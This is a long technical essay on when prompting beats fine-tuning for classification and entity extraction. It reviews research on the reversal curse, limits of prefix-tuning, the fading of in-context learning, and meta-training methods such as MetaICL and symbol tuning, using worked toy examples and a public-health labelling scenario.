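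Momeni and colleagues found the same problem when they put every category's summary in the prompt. On DBpedia, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.6% with all 70 summaries and 91.6% with only the nearest few. The difference was much smaller on CLINC, where it scored 93.9% and 95.3%. *Continual Learning Using Only Large Language Model Prompting* (2024) calls this kind of loss prompt-based forgetting. A team that edits its prompt every week should therefore retest the old topics after each edit, and consider retrieval once the list becomes long.

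### The same facts in a prompt or in the parameters

Prompting also has an advantage when a model must infer something that its data imply but don't state. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. For most datasets, the prompt contained the whole training set. They then measured which of several possible answers had the highest probability under the model.

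One dataset by Berglund and colleagues describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities, every training sentence put the name first. The test gave the description and asked for the name, with three wrong names as alternatives. The prompted model was nearly always right, while the fine-tuned one scored close to zero. This failure to use a learned fact in reverse is called the reversal curse.

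Plain fine-tuning did worse than random guessing among the four names, which would score about 25%. The training set also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names. The fine-tuned model had learned to produce those names after a description, and it chose them whatever the description was. The test therefore measures both a bias towards familiar answers and a failure to reverse facts.

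Prompting had a smaller lead on comparisons between nonsense words. The model saw statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Nonsense words seem to be harder for a prompted model, whose accuracy dropped considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with invented words.

They also tested syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on 69 such pairs gave results somewhat above chance, and prompting did much better. Some conclusions may have been easy to guess from word associations, which would help explain why fine-tuning beat chance.

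### A larger body of knowledge

The most realistic dataset has 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged in a hierarchy copied from the real world. Nonsense words replace their real names, so dogs become "gruds" and mammals become "abmes". Lampinen and colleagues spread the facts over 2,200 short articles and tested four abilities.

- **Rephrasing:** recognising a trained fact in different words. Prompting was somewhat better.
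- **Reversal:** going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds". Prompting was clearly better, but fine-tuning did beat chance.
- **Syllogism:** combining that fact with "abmes are rony" (warm-blooded) to infer that gruds are rony. Prompting was again clearly better.
- **Held-out category:** inferring everything that follows about a category when the articles state only its parent category. This was hard for both methods, and prompting had a minimal advantage.

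The reversal result shows that fine-tuned models can sometimes answer questions that reverse a relation they learned, because other facts in the articles can link the two terms indirectly. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has some basis for associating eagles with birds.

In this experiment, the researchers prompted the model with only a random eighth of the articles used for fine-tuning, because long prompts confused it. The articles repeat many facts, but the sample may have left out some useful ones, which could have lowered the prompted scores.

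Model size also mattered. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, so a team using a small model can't assume that it will reason well over facts in its prompt. All the models tested came from one family.

### Why this doesn't contradict the classification results

These experiments test inference from stated facts, whereas few-shot classification tests how well a model learns to map texts to labels. Suppose the health team trains a model on the sentence "The Marlow virus causes grey fever" and then asks which virus causes grey fever. The answer is in the data, but training only taught the model to predict the disease from the virus.

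In a classification task, the team might instead train the model on 16 questions from the public, each labelled "vaccines" or "food safety", and then have it label a new question. In both training and testing, the model predicts a label from a question, and it never has to produce a question from the word "vaccines". This remains true when the new texts come from a different source, which helps to explain why fine-tuning could still do well on the out-of-distribution inference tests.

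*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the direction of training matters. After ordinary next-word training, models scored close to zero on reversed facts. When the researchers hid parts of the training sentences and trained models to fill them in, accuracy on the celebrity dataset rose to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell to 0% when they never hid the name, because the models had not practised predicting it.

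Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact in a form that worked in both directions. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish these pairs from some pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the models had stored a fact and its reverse as two separate facts, though their test could have missed a more complicated link between them.

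One of Lampinen and colleagues' preliminary experiments is closer to classification, because the model had to learn a procedure from examples of inputs and outputs. The procedure resembled differentiation but had invented rules, such as changing bˣ to xᵇ. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it changed little as the researchers added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. The answers were formulas, not labels, but the results are consistent with fine-tuning benefiting more from additional examples.

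A real labelling task can require both abilities. Suppose the agency's handbook defines a "group 4 event" as an outbreak of a notifiable disease in a closed institution, and another page lists measles as notifiable. To label a report of measles in a care home, the model has to combine these two facts. If the team has the handbook but few labelled reports, it should put the relevant pages in the prompt, since training on the handbook may not enable the model to combine the facts. If the team has many reports already marked as group 4 events, fine-tuning can teach the model the labels directly.

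### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning by using in-context learning to expand the training data.

1. Give the model each training sentence and ask for rephrasings and reversals. "Trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. Put the whole training set in a prompt, add one document from it, and ask the model what follows when it combines that document with the others.
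3. Add the new statements to the original data and fine-tune on both.

Fine-tuning on the expanded data came close to the prompted model's near-perfect score on the celebrity dataset and often did better than prompting on the hierarchy of categories. It also improved scores on rephrased facts, which required no reversal or deduction. When the data included these inferences, training on separate sentences worked better than training on whole documents. In a document that states one fact several ways, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the model may learn less from them.

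The method does the reasoning in one stage before training rather than for each query. The health team could ask a strong model to write out which diseases and institutions qualify as group 4, check the results, and train on them. Whenever the handbook changed, the team would have to generate and check the affected statements again.

A follow-up shows that the improvement doesn't spread to other facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented facts but generated extra inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than one fine-tuned without any extra inferences. The method had added useful statements to the training data but hadn't taught the model to draw such inferences in general. On simple reversals, some of the added statements were probably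 the test answers.

They also tried teaching the fine-tuned model to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This did carry over to the second set of facts, and on syllogisms the model did about as well as with all the facts in its prompt. On reversals with no indirect route to the answer, it still did much worse than prompting. To find a celebrity from a description, it would recall names one at a time and check each one against the description. This works only if the model recalls the right name and recognises it as a match, and it takes much more text than a direct answer.

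Chaudhry and colleagues still found prompting the most effective method for such reversals. But it depends on having the relevant facts in the prompt, so a team with a long handbook needs a reliable way to find the right pages.

### What a fine-tuned model can still do

A team that changes its label set may also want to know whether a model fine-tuned for one task remains useful for others. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one task at a time, then tested it on new datasets for that task and on different tasks.

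Models fine-tuned for classification also did well on other datasets for the same task. They were better than the original model given demonstrations at recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about equally good at classifying sentiment.

Results were much less predictable when fine-tuned models were tested on a different task. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews made the model worse at natural language inference, while fine-tuning on news summaries made it better. Models fine-tuned on classification scored almost zero when asked to write summaries or questions, because they mostly answered with classification labels.

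Part of that failure came from the prompt format, because the prompts for all the tasks had begun with the same symbols. After the researchers changed this, the model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, though it still couldn't write questions. After fine-tuning, the models also gained little from demonstrations and often did worse with them than without. A team therefore can't assume that adding demonstrations of a new category to a fine-tuned model's prompt will work.

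This is evidence for the other half of the generalisation-specialisation trade-off, since fitting a model to one task made it worse at some others. But the loss isn't inevitable. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested language models on general tasks after light fine-tuning for entity extraction. Most scores changed slightly, from a fall of 4.33% to a rise of 3.04%, but scores on DROP, a reading test whose answers are often names, rose by 25 to 45 points. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting varies considerably with the tasks, the model and the stage of training.

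### Fine-tuned extractors and unseen types

A fine-tuned extractor may keep its general abilities and still fail to find a new type of entity. Golde and colleagues trained the extractor GLiNER on different parts of the same dataset. Its average F1 was 45.8 when the training types were similar in meaning to the test types, and 28.0 when they were dissimilar. Scores also fell on a second dataset, though not steadily as the types became less similar.

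Many newer results are weaker evidence about unseen types than they appear to be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the type names in the 15 benchmarks they used also occur in their model's training data. Their model did well even on the rarest third of those types, with a macro-F1 of 58.8, compared with 50.6 for a newer version of GLiNER. These results show that an extractor can handle rare types in new kinds of text, but they don't test types absent from its training data.

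*A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. The researchers fine-tuned an extractor on several biomedical datasets, then applied it to a new dataset by changing only the type definitions in the prompt. It scored 69.2 on disease names, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 63.0. But disease is such a common type in biomedical data that the training data probably included it.

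Cocchieri, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroNER*, tested unseen types. They trained a small BERT-based extractor to use written descriptions of types and report that it beat large language models by up to 16% in F1. It also did better than small extractors that used only type names. A team that expects its label set to change should therefore fine-tune its extractor with descriptions from the start. The team could then try a new type by writing a description before deciding whether to retrain.

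Fine-tuned extractors can also rely too heavily on names they have memorised. *Padārtha* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with Gemini on classical Sanskrit, where the same name can refer to different kinds of entity. When a name had an unusual meaning in context, the fine-tuned models chose the wrong type 27% to 33% of the time, at least as often as they chose the right one. They also found far fewer of the names missing from their training data, while Gemini still found 56% to 67% of them.

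The same habit could cause errors when a definition changes, for example if an extractor has learned to label "HIV" as a disease and the team now wants it labelled as a virus. The team can check for this by scoring three groups of names separately: those in the training data, those not in it, and those whose correct type has changed.

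## Why parameters fitted to one label set can do better

Training that makes a model worse at unfamiliar label types can also make it better at the ones it trained on. Chen and colleagues attributed fine-tuning's lead to this trade-off between generalisation and specialisation, but there are other possible causes. A prompt may be unable to change a model's computation as much as new parameters can. Fine-tuning goes over the examples many times, while a model usually processes its prompt once. A prompted model also relies on what the label words meant in pretraining. Learning to store information in parameters may also compete with learning to use a prompt. Experiments can sometimes distinguish these explanations because they imply different results.

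### One procedure for every task

A prompted model must use the same parameters to turn any set of demonstrations into a classifier. This is a form of amortised inference, in which a model learns one general procedure in advance and reuses it instead of solving each new problem separately. That procedure may not be the best one for any particular label set.

A model with one parameter shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x, the model predicts wx, and the weight w starts at 0. The loss is

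L = ½ · mean (wx − y)²,

and its gradient is (w − 2) · mean(x²). Task A has the examples x = 1 and x = 2, and task B has x = 2 and x = 4. At the start, the gradient is −5 for A and −20 for B.

Now suppose the general procedure takes a single gradient step, with the same step size η for both tasks. The weights become 5η and 20η, and the total squared error in the weights is

(5η − 2)² + (20η − 2)².

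This is smallest when η = 2/17. The table compares that compromise with step sizes fitted to one task. The correct weight is 2 in both tasks.

| Procedure | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared step, η = 2/17 | 0.59 | 2.35 |
| One step fitted to A, η = 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| One step fitted to B, η = 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Separate fitting for each task | 2 | 2 |

The shared step is wrong for both tasks. The step fitted to A is exactly right for A but makes B much worse.

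Real transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can take more than one step. In this example, two shared steps of 0.1 and then 0.4 would give a weight of exactly 2 in both tasks. A cleverer procedure could also work out the right step size from the x values in the prompt. The compromise comes from the limits of the procedure, so it should be smaller in a more capable model.

A perfect general procedure would lose nothing on average. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe a network trained on many tasks as approaching a Bayesian predictor, which considers every task it might be facing and weights each one by its probability given the prompt:

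p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | prompt, task) · p(task | prompt)

No method that sees the same examples can have a lower expected loss than an ideal in-context learner, averaged over the tasks in the learner's training distribution. Fine-tuning can therefore do better only if the real model falls short of this ideal, or if the label set is unusual compared with the model's training tasks. Both are likely when the label set includes a category like "group 4 events".

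If imperfect amortisation causes the gap, the gap should be smaller in models that learn better from prompts. The artificial-grammar experiments fit this prediction, since prompting nearly matched fine-tuning in three of the stronger models, but almost any explanation would predict the same result.

In the MetaNER study, Chen and colleagues checked how well the prompted model had learned to imitate one training step by comparing it with a copy that had taken that step. On 1,000 texts from each dataset, the two models' internal vectors were close. The remaining gap could therefore come from the number of training steps rather than from having to handle many label types. Separating these causes would require meta-training the same model on a narrower range of types and seeing whether its prompted scores improved.

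### What a prompt can't change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prompt can't redirect a model's attention the way fine-tuning can. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The attention layer's output for token i, tᵢ, is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares.

Now place one extra token, s, before the text. If it takes a share a of token i's attention, the other shares shrink in proportion, and the output becomes a mixture:

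A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = a W_V s + (1 − a) tᵢ

W_V is the matrix that turns a token's vector into its value vector. Suppose "fever" gives 60% of its attention to "measles" and 40% to "school". If a prompt takes half of the attention, "measles" gets 30% and "school" gets 20%, so the ratio between them is still 1.5. No choice of s can change that ratio, but fine-tuning can because it changes the matrices that determine the shares.

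Petrov and colleagues tested this with prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the text at every layer. Such a prefix can do anything a text prompt of the same length can do, and more. They first trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they then trained it to sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix-tuning reached 0%.

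Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. One model had trained on four tasks with nothing in the input to show which to do, and a tuned prefix made it do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. A deeper model could combine two known skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, accuracy with a prefix was only 1%.

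In a four-layer model, a LoRA update reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%, so the prefix's failure was not due to having too few parameters.

The strict limit on attention applies only to the first layer. By the second layer, the prompt has changed the vectors that represent the text's tokens, so it can affect how those tokens attend to one another. Petrov and colleagues argue that this influence is still weaker than changing the weights, but they acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and that large pretrained models may behave differently.

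The argument is also compatible with few-shot classification. With many demonstrations, the first part of the mixture becomes a weighted average of the demonstrations' value vectors, and the weights can depend on the new text. A model can look up similar demonstrations and use their labels, as the block-attention experiment suggested, without changing how the words of the new text attend to one another.

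For some tasks, though, looking up similar examples is little help. Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma-2 27B strings of 20 zeros and ones and asked it to label each digit "Even" or "Odd" according to the running parity. Two strings that differ in one digit can need very different answers. The model got barely 2% of the strings completely right with 300 examples in the prompt, but all of them right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro managed about 20% with 100 examples in its prompt, so Gemma's lower score is partly due to the model rather than to prompting in general.

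### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Prompts can be powerful under certain conditions. A follow-up by Petrov's group, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

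These results don't contradict the attention argument, because they depend on the model's weights suiting the task. In Petrov and colleagues' earlier constructions, the virtual token in the prompt worked as a table of answers, so the model only had to read out the right entry and never had to attend to the text in a new way. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that proofs with specially designed weights don't describe the pretrained models people use. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable transformer can approximate any function in a broad class when prompted, but also that for a given single layer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise.

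Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, weaken the objection about special weights. They prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. Their prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of known answers:

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

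K is larger when x is closer to the stored example xᵢ. If two stored answers are 2 and 4, and the first gets three times the weight of the second, the prediction is their weighted average, 2.5. This method again looks up similar examples.

However, their prompt is a soft prompt, made of vectors that an algorithm can set to any values, whereas a team that writes demonstrations has to use real words. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that prompts made of real tokens can't make a fixed transformer solve every task if prompt length can grow only moderately with the size of the task. Finding the best such prompt is also NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can always find it.

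The number of possible prompts limits what very short prompts can do. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign two labels to 20 texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one-token prompts can produce at most 32,000 of them. But there are about a billion possible two-token prompts, so counting alone doesn't show that any labelling is out of reach for a prompt of ordinary length.

Yu and colleagues also prove that prompts much longer than the task tend to make a model give the same answer to every query of the same length and last token. Bertsch and colleagues found large gains from 1,000 demonstrations, so useful long prompts can avoid this. Theorems about what is possible or typical are of little help in predicting how well a prompt of ten carefully chosen sentences will work.

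### One coin or two

Genewein and colleagues tested the limits of prompts on small networks trained to predict coin flips, a task where they could calculate the ideal prediction. In pretraining, each sequence came from a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips of such a coin, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

They first adapted the networks to a coin with a 20% chance of heads. They tried every possible sequence of six real flips as a prompt, but none reached the best possible performance. An ideal predictor gives a 25% chance of heads after seeing one head in six flips and 12.5% after seeing none, so no prompt of six flips makes it predict exactly 20%. A soft prompt of the same length did reach the best possible performance, as did most methods that changed the weights.

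Prompts failed when each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or 80% chance of heads. Suppose a sequence starts with six heads and four tails. Someone who knows about the two coins would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 76%, because the 80% coin is now 16 times as likely as the other. The pretrained predictor gives 58%. After four heads and six tails, the correct probability is 24%, but the predictor gives 42%.

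No prompt made of real coin flips can correct both errors, because a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails pulls both predictions towards 50%, and an unequal one pushes both in the same direction. Soft prompts helped but did not reach the best possible performance, even when Genewein and colleagues lengthened them from 6 vectors to 25. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached it in the transformer.

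The two-coin experiment shows that weights can express something the tested prompts can't. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes better use of a few examples, because each method was trained on 256,000 sequences. A health team with ten sentences is more likely to be limited by too little information than by what its prompt can express.

### Many passes over the examples

Fine-tuning can reuse an example after the model has changed. In the one-parameter model, repeated steps on task A with a step size of 0.1 move the weight from 0 to 0.5 after one step, 0.88 after two, and 1.97 after 15. Each step corrects part of the error that remained after the previous one. A prompted model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such corrections it could make before it starts to answer.

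If repetition is the cause, fine-tuning should lose much of its lead when it trains for only one pass. Bornschein and colleagues' experiments give good evidence that repetition matters. The best single setting across all the reasoning tasks was 15 epochs for all three sizes of Gemma-2. They tried no more than 15, so more might have helped.

Repeating demonstrations in a prompt, by contrast, lowered accuracy in the grammar experiments. Unlike repeated training on an example, repeating a demonstration adds text for the model to process without changing its weights.

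However, the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of the total amount of training. One pass with a small learning rate barely changes the model, but one pass with a larger rate might do as well as several passes with the small rate. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each number of passes.

### What the label words already mean

A prompted model is strongly biased toward the usual meanings of label words like "positive" and "disease". Fine-tuning can change the weights behind that bias, so its advantage should be largest when a label's definition conflicts with the word's usual meaning, and smaller when the label name is familiar or neutral.

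Tests with flipped labels support this. Bornschein and colleagues used a task called Navigate, in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and reversed the answers so that "No" meant a return to the start. Prompted Gemma-2 27B had severe difficulty with the reversed task, while fine-tuning did much better. With fewer than ten examples, though, part of fine-tuning's lead was misleading. The fine-tuned model was close to guessing, which still scored better than the prompted model, because the prompted model solved the original problem and therefore gave the wrong label.

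The fine-tuned model also did much better when every training example and test prompt included an instruction that all the answers were flipped. A team that fine-tunes on an unusual definition should therefore keep that definition in the input.

The Bayesian account explains only some of this resistance. Suppose a model initially assigns the normal meaning 1,000 times the probability of the flipped one, and each demonstration is nine times as probable under the flipped meaning. After four demonstrations, the flipped meaning would be more than six times as likely as the normal one. Yet Kossen and colleagues found that models remained less certain with flipped labels even after many demonstrations. Either pretraining gave flipped meanings almost no probability, or the models don't combine evidence in this way.

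Label meanings also can't explain every gap. The artificial grammars had no label names, but fine-tuning still did better in most models. MetaNER's prompts probably had no misleading names either, since they seem to have used numbered placeholders.

### Competition between weights and context

Researchers use the term "in-weights learning" for what a model learns through gradient updates. A model that relies heavily on this knowledge could make less use of its prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with small transformers and images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each.

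Every training sequence had eight labelled images of characters, followed by one for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues called bursty, the character to label also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could copy the label from them instead.

They then tested in-context learning on new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the models could get the answer only from the examples in the sequence. They tested in-weights learning on characters from training, with no matching example in the sequence, so the labels had to come from the models' weights.

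More bursty sequences improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and giving each character several possible labels also increased in-context learning. This fits the improvement Chen and colleagues got from numbered placeholders.

But when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural languages, one model could both memorise the common characters and use the examples for new ones. Its accuracy on the rare characters in its training data never rose above chance on the memory test.

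Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with up to 50 million training steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier study. In-context learning appeared, then faded and was slowly replaced by in-weights learning, even though every training sequence contained the information needed to copy the answer. The training loss kept falling during this change, so it did not show that the model was losing an ability.

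More characters and a moderately uneven distribution slowed the decline of in-context learning, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Deeper models did not keep in-context learning for longer. Singh and colleagues also saw in-context learning rise and fall when they replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA models, but they didn't train a language model on ordinary text.

Later researchers disagree about why in-context learning fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the two strategies help each other as well as compete. In-context learning persisted when the example in the context was the same image as the one to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the same character. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes how the competition develops in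 a two-layer transformer. During training, its weights changed mostly along four directions, three supporting in-context learning and one supporting memorised associations.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that in-context learning can fade without two mechanisms competing. On this account, throughout training, the model moves towards a solution that memorises its training tasks. Early on, its rough version of that solution happens to resemble one that works for any task. As the fit becomes more exact, the model loses its general ability. If this is right, the trade-off depends partly on how closely a model fits its training tasks.

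These experiments show that the same model can get better at familiar categories while getting worse at learning new ones from context. They don't explain why fine-tuning on five examples of a type beats putting the same five in a prompt. In-weights learning was very slow in Chan and colleagues' models, which could learn a new character from four examples in context but never memorised the rare characters.

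Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models gained little from demonstrations, as expected if fine-tuning and in-context learning compete. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that in-context learning faded quickly when models were trained with randomly chosen examples in their context, so the choice of those examples can affect whether a model keeps using its prompt.

### Is in-context learning a kind of gradient descent?

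Some researchers have suggested that a transformer runs something like gradient descent on the demonstrations as it reads them. If so, prompting and fine-tuning would be two versions of the same process, and the difference in their performance might come only from the number and quality of the steps.

The one-parameter model shows why this is plausible. After one step from a weight of 0, the prediction for a new x is

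η · mean(xᵢyᵢ) · x = η · mean(yᵢ · xᵢx).

Each example contributes its label yᵢ, weighted by the product xᵢx. A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum by comparing the new input with each example and adding up the weighted labels. For task A with η = 2/17 and a new x of 3, it would predict 1.76, the same as the updated weight of 0.59. The correct answer is 6, so one step is not enough.

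*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence from transformers trained on problems like this. Akyürek and colleagues showed that such transformers can imitate gradient descent and other standard methods for fitting a line. Ahn and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the best solution is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before using it. Each additional layer can take another step.

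Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a different approach. They prove that a transformer block gives the same output with a context as it would without the context but with slightly different weights in its feed-forward network. The basic idea is simple algebra. Let a be the vector that reaches a weight matrix W without the demonstrations, and let c be the change the demonstrations make to it. Then

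W(a + c) = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W c aᵀ / ‖a‖².

If W = 3, a = 2 and c = 0.5, both sides are 7.5, because raising the weight to 3.75 has the same effect as raising the input to 2.5.

But this equality holds for any context, including one full of wrong labels, so it doesn't show that the change improves the model's answers. ΔW also depends on the new text, through a. The implied update is different for every query, whereas fine-tuning makes one update and uses it for all of them.

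There are stronger reasons to doubt that ordinary prompting is gradient descent on the demonstrations. A gradient step on all the demonstrations together would give the same result whatever their order, but reordering them in a prompt changes language models' answers. Prompted models also handle reversed facts far better than fine-tuned ones. In the grammar experiments, the two differed in which strings were hard for them.

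The random-label experiment is a weaker objection than it first seemed. If demonstrations work like training data, wrong labels should seriously hurt performance, and Kossen and colleagues found that they do in larger models and longer prompts. Their results are compatible with some kind of learning from the labels, but don't show that it works by gradient descent.

MetaNER doesn't settle the question either, because Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate a gradient step. Gradient descent is probably a good description of what some small transformers trained on regression do, and it is one of several possible mechanisms in a large language model.

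### Telling the explanations apart

Existing experiments show that label meanings are not the only cause, and that prompting can fail, at least in small models, on tasks the model can learn through a small change to its weights. They do not separate the effect of imperfect amortisation from that of the number of training steps, because a fully fine-tuned model is both fitted to one label set and trained for longer. Bornschein and colleagues' parity result could come from either, or from a limit on what Gemma can do with a prompt.

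Each cause suggests a different experiment on the same model and examples.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure has to serve every task | Meta-train on a narrower range of label types, then prompt | Prompted scores rise for those types |
| Prompts can't express the solution | Train a soft prompt and a LoRA update on the same examples | LoRA stays ahead after careful tuning of both |
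| Fine-tuning makes many passes | Compare one pass with 15, choosing the best learning rate for each | One pass loses most of the lead |
| Label words have strong usual meanings | Use neutral label names with both methods | The gap shrinks |
| In-weights learning replaces in-context learning | Prompt checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining | Later checkpoints learn less from demonstrations |

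A low score in the soft-prompt comparison could mean that no good soft prompt exists or that training failed to find one. The same is true of the poor prompt-tuning results in the T-Few experiments.

Even a clear result would not reveal the mechanism inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims about how an ability arises. Researchers should find a specific feature or circuit that predicts the ability, show that removing it removes the ability and restoring it brings the ability back, and have a simple mathematical model of when the ability appears. The experiments comparing prompting and fine-tuning for entity extraction fall well short of this standard.

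A team can run two of the tests in the table with few resources. If neutral label names close the gap, the team can keep prompting and rename its labels. If fine-tuning beats prompting after 15 passes but not after one, the team has a good reason to train for longer.

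## Fine-tuning a model to use its demonstrations

A team can also fine-tune a model with demonstrations in its prompt, for one of two purposes. Meta-training, as in MetaNER, trains the model on many other tasks so that it gets better at learning from a prompt. The model's parameters then stay fixed for new tasks. Combined tuning aims only for a high score on one label set. It trains the model on examples from the team's own task and uses the same examples as demonstrations.

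### Meta-training for tasks that come later

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) meta-trained GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) on up to 61 tasks at a time. For each training sequence, they drew 17 examples from one task, put 16 in the prompt with their answers, and trained the model to answer the last one. They then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on, with 16 examples per task in total.

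The table gives results for 26 tasks with small datasets and for eight natural language inference tasks. The meta-training for the second group included no inference tasks. The prompted models used the "channel" method, which scores the text given each label. "Worst" is the lowest score over five sets of examples, averaged over tasks.

| Method | Small datasets, average | Small datasets, worst | Inference, average | Inference, worst |
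|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 43.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 34.8 |
| Meta-trained, then prompted | 49.1 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 32.8 |
| Meta-trained, then fine-tuned | 52.0 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 44.6 |

As with MetaNER, fine-tuning the meta-trained model gave a higher average score than prompting it, but by only 2 to 3 points. An unlucky set of examples also lowered the fine-tuned model's score more. Across the seven ways Min and colleagues split their tasks, the fine-tuned model had the higher average in six, but the prompted model's worst score was higher in four.

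These training prompts used real label names, so the model could sometimes guess a task without learning from the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed this shortcut from 22 classification datasets by deleting the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. They trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on the resulting prompts and tested them on 11 other tasks, with four examples per label. Random guessing would score 42.4% on these tasks.

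| Parameters | Real labels and instructions: before and after | Arbitrary labels, no instructions: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9%, 57.6% | 44.2%, 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3%, 75.5% | 50.5%, 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2%, 84.4% | 58.1%, 63.6% |

Symbol tuning helped much more with arbitrary labels than with real ones, and the largest gains, 9 to 16 points, came when prompts with arbitrary labels included instructions. It also made the models 26 to 34 points better at following flipped labels, although on average they still did little better than guessing. The smallest model got worse at ordinary prompts, and Wei and colleagues suspect that it overfitted and lost some of what it had learned about real labels. MetaNER's training kept about a fifth of the type names, which may be safer for a small model, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

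More recent work suggests that newer models still need this kind of training. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning makes models worse at tasks that require them to adapt closely to the examples in the prompt. It instead trains models that have not been instruction-tuned, such as the base version of Qwen3-14B, on a large collection of varied tasks. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) uses the same method, with more than 40 datasets, to predict how individual people would label a text.

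Meta-training can take a lot of compute. *MachineLearningLM* used 3 million artificial tasks with up to ten labels each, and training took 300 hours on 40 A100 GPUs. A team with one label set would normally download a meta-trained model instead of training its own.

### Combined tuning, step by step

Bornschein and colleagues tested combined tuning against prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. For the health team, the procedure would be as follows.

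1. Choose how many demonstrations to use, such as five, and put the ten labelled sentences in a random order.
2. Take the next sentence as the target. Draw up to five of the earlier sentences at random and place them before it, each with its entities.
3. Have the model label the target, and record the loss for prequential selection of the settings.
4. Add the target's correct answer to the sequence and take a gradient step on the loss over every answer. Repeat this a chosen number of times, drawing new demonstrations each time.
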